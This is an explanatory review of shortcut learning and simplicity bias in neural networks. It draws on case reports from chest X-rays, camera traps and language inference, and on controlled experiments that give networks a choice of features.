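# Shortcut learning in neural networks: the evidence and the mechanisms that make training favour simple solutions

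## What shortcut learning is

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network learns a rule that its designers did not intend. The rule works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. For example, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them will label most photographs of cows correctly, because most show grass, but will miss a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used the term to group problems that separate fields had studied as dataset bias, covariate shift (a change in the inputs between training and use) and, in animal psychology, unintended cue learning.

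The unintended rule is often simpler than the intended one, and many researchers suspect that this is not a coincidence. Training seems to favour simple functions even when the network could compute more complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier work had used this bias to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still do well on new data. Whether it also explains shortcuts depends on what "simple" means and which part of training produces the bias.

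### From weights to a decision rule

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel as input, transforms it through layers of multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear step, and outputs a score for each possible label. The weights determine which decision rule the network applies. A large enough network can approximate almost any rule, so training amounts to picking one from an enormous range.

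Training starts from random weights. The network processes some labelled examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number. Calculus then gives the gradient, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were moved slightly on its own. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The procedure follows the local slope of the loss and never compares candidate rules with each other.

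The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50 per cent, 0.01 if it is 99 per cent, and 4.6 if it is 1 per cent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's score also shrinks as the prediction improves. Its size is one minus the probability of the correct label, so it is a fiftieth as large at 99 per cent as at 50 per cent. This is one reason why, according to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

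Developers usually split their labelled data at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. This is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test because both parts come from the same distribution. It can detect that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a pattern present in both parts. Detecting that requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data drawn differently, usually so that the shortcut and the intended feature indicate different labels.

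### Stars, moons and rats

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested sets, from largest to smallest: all possible rules, those that fit the training data, those that also pass an i.i.d. test, and the intended rule, which passes out-of-distribution tests as well. A rule that fits the training data but fails the i.i.d. test overfits. A shortcut passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution tests. The intended rule is the one people want the network to learn, and the data may not identify it.

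In their toy example, a fully connected network with three layers learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by the object's shape, by the number of white pixels (the stars are bigger), or by location. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance on pictures that break the link between location and category, so it had learned location.

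Location is arguably easier than shape for this network, although people find shape the obvious answer. The network receives pixels, and the location rule is very simple in that form, because it only requires adding up the brightness in the two star corners, subtracting the brightness in the other two, and checking the sign. The same rule looks awkward when described by the object's position, since the stars occupy two opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the moons. Shape has no formula this simple. Counting white pixels is also simple, but it separates the classes by a smaller gap, because the two totals differ only by the difference in size between a star and a moon. How simple a rule is therefore depends on the form of the input and on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position,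 could not have taken this shortcut.

More pictures with the same layout would not have helped. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists the problem as impossible to solve when the misleading cue agrees with the label in every training example and the developer has no other information.

Something similar happens in animals. Laboratory rats learned to navigate a maze, apparently by seeing subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This surprised the experimenters, because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the same researchers, places the laboratory at Oxford. The story is an anecdote based on a personal communication from the early 1990s, which its source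 confirmed by email in 2019. It illustrates why good performance on a test does not reveal how the subject achieved it.

### Predictivity and availability

In the stars-and-moons data, location and shape indicate the label equally well, so something other than reliability must have determined which one the network used. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, so a feature that points to the right label in nine cases out of ten has a predictivity of 0.9. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. A background that fills most of a photograph is more available than a small animal in the foreground, even if the animal indicates the label more reliably.

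Hermann and colleagues reserve the term "shortcut feature" for one that is more available and less predictive than the core feature, the property that defines the category. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts more broadly, including those that predict as well as the core feature during training, as location does. Many papers say "spurious" instead of "shortcut". Hermann and colleagues treat the words as near-synonyms, though "spurious" tends to suggest an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" any feature that a model easily comes to rely on.

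Availability cannot explain why networks use a feature if that use is the only evidence that the feature is available. Experimenters can avoid this circularity by setting availability themselves, for instance by enlarging one object in an image, and then seeing which feature the network uses. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that any such definition has to compare one feature with another.

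### What counts as simple

The literature also uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*), four of which matter most here.

- Number of linear pieces. Shah and colleagues count the fewest straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to reach the best possible accuracy with a given feature. If all positives lie above zero and all negatives below, one threshold is enough; five alternating bands of positives and negatives need four.
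- Frequency. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, break a function into waves and take the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave. A gradual change from dark to light scores low and a fine checkerboard scores high.
- Sensitivity to input changes. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, count how many single-bit flips change the output, averaged over all inputs. For strings of *n* bits, "report the first bit" scores 1, a majority vote scores on the order of √*n*, and parity (is the number of ones odd or even?) scores *n*, the maximum.
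- Description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to record the labels once the rule is known. "Cow if there is grass" is short to state, but every cow on a beach costs extra.

These measures can disagree sharply. Parity can be stated in one line of text, yet no function is more sensitive. For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, sensitivity is the better guide to difficulty. Hahn and Rofin report that transformers struggle to learn parity even though short programs for it exist, while older recurrent networks fit it easily. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity for every input length, because its average sensitivity grows too slowly, and that two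 layers are enough in principle.

A function can also have low average sensitivity but a long description. One example is a function that reports the first bit of a 20-bit string but gives the opposite answer for a random one in a thousand of the million or so strings. These exceptions raise the average sensitivity only from 1 to about 1.04, but listing them takes roughly 12,000 bits.

Teney and colleagues, however, found that frequency, compressibility and a related measure based on polynomials correlate closely across networks with random weights. The two findings can both be true, because the measures may agree on the functions that networks typically compute but disagree on a particular rule, and disputes about shortcuts usually concern a particular rule. The measures also differ in how easy they are to apply. According to *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*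 (2026), description length is hard to quantify for trained networks, and counts of linear regions depend on the architecture and are hard to estimate at scale.

One advantage of description length is that it can be used to work out when a more complex rule should be preferred. In the account by Marty and colleagues, the number of bits needed to state a rule is fixed, while the number needed to encode its errors grows with the number of examples. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state than a shortcut, but its errors take a tenth of a bit less per example to encode. The complex rule then has the shorter total only when there are more than 10,000 examples. If the two rules predict equally well, the shortcut has the shorter total however many examples there are.

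### Preferring a simple rule and failing to fit

Writers on simplicity bias often run together three situations that differ in what the training data contain.

| The training data contain | The network ends up with | Underfitting? | The failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple rule and a complex rule that fit equally well | The simple rule | No | Only on an out-of-distribution test |
| A simple rule that fits fairly well and a complex rule that fits better | The simple rule | Yes | On similar data too |
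| A complex rule, and no simple rule better than chance | No working rule | Yes | On similar data too |

Underfitting means failing to fit a pattern in the training data. The location rule in the stars and moons example fits every training picture, so learning it is not underfitting. Shah and colleagues produced the same situation with synthetic data in which every feature was perfectly predictive, but one needed a single threshold and many others needed several. The networks used the one-threshold feature and ignored the rest.

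They then made the simple feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it alone could reach at most 95 per cent accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100 per cent. The networks still relied on the simple feature. This is a stronger result because the complex rule would have fit the training data better. Training accuracy can hide this underfitting, since a large network may memorise the remaining examples without learning the pattern behind them. Accuracy on similar, unseen data is a safer check.

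A network can also fail when no shortcut is available. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities. They picked a hidden random subset of the *d* input bits and labelled each input by whether that subset contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks were wide enough to represent every such rule. Learning grew harder as *d* increased, and at around 30 bits accuracy did not rise above chance in reasonable time.

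Their explanation is that the gradient barely depends on which subset of bits produced the labels. Across all 2^*d* possible subsets, the gradient's variance is at most *G*²/2^*d*, where *G* bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 bits there are about a billion subsets, so the gradient provides almost no information about which one is right. The bound holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider networks.

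If simplicity means description length, it predicts the opposite. Naming the subset takes 30 bits and the rule saves one bit per example, so an ideal compressor would adopt the rule after a modest number of examples. Marty and colleagues partly allow for this by letting a rule's length depend on the learner, so a rule that is short for a person may be long for a network. But the theory then only restates the outcome unless someone measures that length independently of what the network learned.

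The distinction matters most for multi-region rules, whose positive cases lie in several separate parts of the input space. Shah and colleagues mention that their banded features belong to a family that gradient methods fail to learn when there are many bands, although SGD learns five or seven bands quickly. If a network misses such a rule, poor accuracy alone doesn't show whether it learned a simpler substitute or had no usable gradient.

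### Where the preference could come from

Geirhos and colleagues say that the data, architecture, loss and optimiser all influence which solutions a network learns easily, and that the interactions between them are poorly understood. They cite work showing that SGD and its variants favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues dispute that the optimiser is the main source of this preference. They examined untrained networks and found that common designs already compute mostly simple functions, while other designs do not. They therefore attribute much of the preference to the architecture.

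A bias present at the start may not last through training. Das and colleagues trained the same image classifier several times, varying the overall size of its random starting weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, every network fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6 to 85.0 per cent depending on the starting scale. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread shrank to 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned version of SGD it vanished. They conclude that a trained network's bias depends on the whole training procedure. However, they measured accuracy and did not test whether the less accurate networks had learned more complex functions or relied on shortcuts.

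To show that any one of the four is responsible for a failure, an experiment has to vary it while holding the other three fixed. Case reports describe failures noticed in finished systems, without this kind of controlled comparison, which limits what they can establish about the cause.

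## Case reports from medical imaging, photographs and language

Researchers found most documented shortcuts by testing a finished system in a new setting or by tracing which parts of the input its answers depended on. To show that a particular cue is responsible, they also have to change it and check whether the output changes.

### Chest X-rays

Radiology has the best-measured cases. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained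 on X-rays from both systems scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the higher figure came from recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray. At Mount Sinai 34.2 per cent of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining any of them for disease, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers scored the same network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

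A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. In their review, Geirhos and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the pneumonia network itself, but the result shows only that the information was available to that network, not that it was used.

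Zech and colleagues got better evidence that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue by varying how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent in every set but changed the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
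|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did, but only at the familiar hospitals. Since the sets differed by design only in where the cases came from, this is good evidence that the hospital cue inflated the internal scores. The evidence that the cue made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. Scores there fell, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals also did better in Indiana than the networks trained on either one alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

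In a more extreme case, several teams built COVID-19 training sets with X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Their network lost half its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from the same region, also did well on similar images and badly on the other dataset.

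DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. X-rays carry a small marker labelling the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive image and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images and are not averages over the dataset.

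They also checked other explanations for the gap. A small convolutional network and a simple linear classifier showed the same gap, so the size of the original network did not cause it. The gap also remained when they counted Valencia X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease on them.

A good score at a new hospital would not have ruled out a shortcut either. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals they never trained on. If such a property is correlated with the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, the shortcut still works. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, by Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), reports that training a pneumonia network to disregard the direction of the beam improved its predictions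 at outside hospitals.

More recent work treats shortcuts as a common problem in medical data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls them a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable imaging models. Citing earlier studies, it adds that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular architectures, and that more data does not necessarily help. The paper presents software that screens X-ray collections for such problems before training.

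### Horses, aeroplanes and camera traps

The best-known photographic case involved a Fisher-vector classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses by a copyright tag. This older method summarises small image patches statistically and then separates the classes with a linear boundary. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a neural network. On the horse photographs of a public benchmark, the two had almost the same average precision (another measure of ranking), 81.60 per cent for the network and 80.45 per cent for the Fisher-vector classifier.

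The researchers then traced each output back to the pixels that had contributed most to it. For the older classifier, these were often in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer detected the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

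The network had its own shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its pixel maps by eye but found with software that grouped similar maps. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had filled out each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this added plain strips of blue sky, which the network used to identify aeroplanes. Its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the photographs differently.

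In the horse comparison, one learner used the tag and the other did not, but architecture may not explain the difference, because their training data also differed. The neural network had already trained on a different image collection, and Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned it on a later edition of the benchmark.

Backgrounds are harder to isolate than tags. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from camera traps. These fixed cameras fire when an animal passes, so the background at each location stays nearly the same. Their network, trained at ten locations in the American Southwest, misclassified 19.06 per cent of new images from those locations and 41.04 per cent of images from nine others. The mix of species was similar in both groups. When they trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per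 cent.

Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. It is hard to say how much of the original gap the background caused, because cropping also removes the need to find a small animal in a large picture, and it does not remove any differences in lighting and camera. *WildIng* (2026) still uses these photographs, along with a collection from the Serengeti, to test how well wildlife models perform when the region changes.

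The cow-on-the-beach example comes from the same paper by Beery and colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence than the camera-trap results. The researchers ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. "Cow" was the top label for the one taken in a pasture but was not among the top five for the two taken at the seaside. Nobody outside the company could check what data the service was trained on.

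### Do image networks prefer texture to shape?

The texture dispute concerns image networks in general rather than a flaw in one dataset. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They made 1,280 test images with an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

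They also measured how well a network could do the original task using texture. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full ResNet-50. They then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a guide to the category. ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81 per cent of the time. The same architecture can evidently learn to use shape, so the original preference depended heavily on the data.

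Later studies dispute the measurement. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture cue fills the whole picture while the shape cue takes up only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and found that shape scores rose substantially across 86 networks, without any change to the networks. The rise was as large as the rise from training on repainted images. Some of the apparent gain from that training may therefore come from ignoring backgrounds rather than from better use of shape.

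Many of the test images are also hard to recognise at all, as the 2018 paper noted. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let ImageNet networks answer with any label they had learned. The networks named the shape category for 4 per cent of the images and the texture category for 21 per cent. The usual score does not reflect this because it counts only answers that match one of the two cues. A network that names the shape for 8 per cent of images and the texture for 2 per cent gets the same score as one that names the shape for 80 per cent and the texture for 20 per cent.

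Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting shape and texture in conflict. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away. It kept 83 per cent when the picture was cut into a coarse grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

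The comparison is uneven. By the study's own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so we should expect the shuffle to do more damage.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, and Burgert and colleagues count small contours as shape. Under either definition, the older networks depended on local detail much more than people do and did not need the overall arrangement. The 2025 results undermine the idea that the architecture of convolutional networks makes them behave this way. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent of its accuracy under the finer shuffle. Reliance also varied by field, with networks for medical images depending more on colour and networks for satellite and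 aerial images more on texture.

Even so, the original score is still in use. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses it to measure shape bias in networks trained on a regime modelled on how human sight develops.

### Word overlap and causal questions

The clearest case from language comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That rule works for many pairs but fails for "the lawyer thanked the judge" and "the judge thanked the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 test pairs, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them.

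They tested four models, including BERT, a transformer that was then among the best available and scored about 84 per cent on the standard test. All four models were almost always correct on pairs where the rule gives the right answer. On the other pairs, accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, where guessing would give 50, and BERT was wrong on every pair that only swapped subject and object. Linguists scored 97 per cent and online workers 76 per cent, so the sentences were not impossibly hard. The workers did equally well on both kinds of pair, so they were probably not using the overlap rule.

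Adding 30,000 new pairs of the same kinds to the training data, an increase of about 8 per cent, largely fixed the problem in most of the models. BERT's score on the standard test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent, so that test could not have distinguished the repaired model from the faulty one. The fix did not always carry over to sentence types missing from the new pairs. When the new pairs included passive sentences only where the answer was "no", BERT scored zero on passives where the answer was "yes", probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

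BERT is far smaller than current language models, and shortcut learning might be less of a problem in larger models or in those trained to reason step by step. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, offer some evidence on this from 1,360 scenarios that pose causal questions. They counted how often a model answered from correlation alone, for instance by inferring that a drug works because the people who take it recover more often.

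| Model | Correlational answers to causal questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% |

The rate falls with each newer OpenAI model, but Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is much older than GPT-5.2, has the lowest rate. Prompt wording also seems to matter a great deal. Llama's rate was 3.8 per cent in a larger run with revised prompts, and the difference between its two rates is almost as big as the one between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2. The six models differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

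Chang and Geng also tried to correct the wrong answers. Feedback on the answer alone fixed 31.4 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's errors and 24.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's, while criticism of the causal reasoning fixed 90.5 and 77.6 per cent. Both models could evidently reach the right answer in most of these cases but had not done so unprompted. This resembles a shortcut, though it is one in the strict sense only if correlational answers did well on the training data, which the study did not examine.

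### What the training data rewarded

Evidence that a network used an unintended cue does not show that it relied on the cue because the cue was simple. That conclusion also requires that the data provided some incentive to learn another rule, and case reports seldom establish whether the data did.

In the first dataset used to train the COVID-19 networks, the source of an image predicted the label perfectly, while the disease does not always leave visible signs on an X-ray. Even a learner with no preference for simple rules would have used the source. The pneumonia case is similar, because ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave a better score (0.861) than the network achieved within either hospital. The most accurate rule for the pooled data would combine the hospital with the state of the lungs, and the network's score of 0.931 suggests that it did roughly that. High predictivity is enough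 to explain both cases, without appeal to availability.

Unusually, McCoy and colleagues counted the evidence for and against the overlap rule in their models' training set. They found 2,158 pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. The contradicting pairs put only weak pressure on the models to learn a better rule, because they made up less than 0.07 per cent of the 392,702 training examples. About half of them had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could have got those right with a second crude rule ("answer no if there is a *not*"). Still, a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input did noticeably better on some of the misleading pairs after training on the same data. The training set therefore held some usable evidence against the shortcut, and whether a model learned from it depended partly on the model's design.

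Case reports are also poor evidence of how common shortcuts are, because researchers rarely publish a paper about a network that works as intended at a new hospital. Studies that report every comparison have more mixed results. Zech and colleagues found that networks performed significantly worse on outside data in three of five comparisons. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness or contrast that would reveal the diagnosis. It found them in the one collection that computer scientists had assembled and in none of the three that medical professionals had curated. Sharpness and contrast are only two of many possible cues, however. DeGrave and colleagues took their Valencia positives from BIMCV, the source of one of the three medically curated collections, and paired them with negatives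 from elsewhere, and their networks still failed on outside images.

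## Experiments that give networks a choice of features

Case reports rarely show whether a network had any reason to learn a better rule than the shortcut. Experimenters can settle this by building the training data themselves. They make two or more features predict the label, train a network, and test it on examples where the features indicate different labels. Suppose the training images show only red circles, labelled A, and blue squares, labelled B. If the network then labels a blue circle A, it is relying on shape, and if it labels it B, it is relying on colour.

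Experimenters can keep both features equally reliable, as location and shape were in the stars-and-moons pictures, or make one less reliable or harder to extract without changing anything else.

### Equally reliable features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these features always varied together, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either feature was enough to predict the label. They trained two standard convolutional networks, then tested how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature from each network's internal activity. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier to recover than texture.

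Untrained networks with random weights showed the same order, which gives an estimate of availability that does not depend on what the network later learns. In some layers, the losing feature was harder to recover after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The networks here favoured shape over texture, while the ImageNet networks in the texture dispute seemed to favour texture. ResNet-50, one of the two architectures, was used in both cases. The availability of "texture" evidently depends on the pictures.

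Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured networks' answers instead of their internal activity. They trained networks on small pictures in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each gave the label. Then they tested the networks on every combination of the four cues and counted how often the answer matched each cue. With three classes, a network that uses only colour matches colour 100 per cent of the time and each other cue 33.3 per cent of the time, by chance.

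A fully connected network and a vision transformer came close to that result. A convolutional network also followed colour almost perfectly, with a slight influence from scale, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale became dominant. The order hardly changed across ten random starting points.

They also estimated how complex each cue is on its own, by looking for the smallest convolutional network that could fit its labels with under 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Networks preferred the cues in the same order, from simplest to most complex. Testing a theory based on description length requires a separate measurement of this kind, but this one covers only four cues, and a random ranking of four would match one time in 24.

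On photographs of faces labelled by ethnicity, gender and age, the networks favoured those features in that order. None of the three accounted for their near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

### What a network represents and what it uses

Recovering a feature from a network's internal activity does not show that the network relies on it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this by training a fully connected network to report two unrelated features through separate outputs, so it did not have to choose between them. The easy feature was the value of a single input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd.

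The network learned to report both the easy and the hard feature perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The rest of the gap seems to reflect the many ways of computing the hard feature. When the researchers counted all activity related to its four bits, not just the final odd-or-even answer, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

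Features present in half of the examples also took up more of the networks' activity than features present in a tenth, and transformers represented the features they output early more strongly than those they output late. The preference for easy features can reverse. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to produce labels for colour, texture and shape together. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour fastest. Behavioural tests are therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the strength of a representation.

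### When the harder feature is more reliable

Hermann and Lampinen ran such a test with 32-bit strings. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one based on exclusive-or (whether two bits differ). The hard feature matched the label in 90 per cent of the examples. To measure how much the network used each feature, they tested it on strings where the other feature was random.

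When the easy feature matched the label in only 80 per cent of the examples, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one predicted the label better. But the network had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to learn the hard feature well.

More training data can change which feature a network learns to use. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) defined each feature as the parity of a hidden half of the bits in a block, so features with longer blocks were harder to learn. One feature had 8 bits and matched the label 85 per cent of the time, while the other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50 to 100 per cent. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a fully connected network and a small transformer learned to use the more predictive feature for every combination of block length and match rate.

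A harder version combined five weak features, each right 60 per cent of the time, with one strong feature that was always right. Given 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but when the strong feature had 10 or more bits, they mostly memorised the examples instead of using it. However, when the weak features were easiest, at 2 bits each, the networks learned strong features of up to 12 bits. This is surprising, because if easy features simply kept networks from learning hard ones, the easiest weak features should have interfered most. The shorter weak features also left fewer distracting bits in the input, which may explain the result.

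Unlimited fresh examples improved the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse, and sometimes the transformer learned almost nothing. It may have needed longer training, since transformers took longer to fit larger datasets in Paren's simpler experiments.

Marty and colleagues looked for the amount of data at which a network switches from relying on one feature to relying on another. They measured reliance on a feature by shuffling it across the test examples and recording how much accuracy fell. As they made a misleading colour cue less reliable, networks stopped relying on it with less data. This fits their description-length account, in which each error a simple rule makes adds to the total description length.

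### Measuring bias against the best possible classifier

Even an ideal classifier will make some use of a shortcut that carries information about the label, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relies on the shortcut than an ideal classifier does.

Each of their examples starts with a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *s* for the shortcut and *c* for the core feature. Both numbers come from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred above zero for the label +1 and equally far below zero for −1. The distance of the centre from zero sets the predictivity, which is how often the number's sign matches the label. A distance of 1.28 gives 90 per cent, and 1.04 gives 85 per cent. Among examples with the same label, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

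The network never receives *s* and *c* directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *a*₁ *s* *w*₁ + *a*₂ *c* *w*₂,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are random directions of length one. The factors *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amplification. Raising *a*₁ makes the shortcut vary over a wider range without making it more reliable, much as turning up the volume of a voice does not make it more truthful. The second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through one or more layers of a fixed random network before adding it to the input. A deeply nested feature is still present, but the trained network has to undo more steps to recover it.

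After training, the researchers tested each network on *n* = 900 points covering a grid of values of *s* and *c*. With *d* = 1 when the network answers "positive" and 0 when it answers "negative",

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σ *d* · sign(*s*)| − |Σ *d* · sign(*c*)| ).

A network's reliance score is +1 if it follows only the shortcut, −1 if it follows only the core feature, and 0 if it follows both equally. Its shortcut bias is this score minus the score of the optimal classifier, which has a straight decision boundary for these data.

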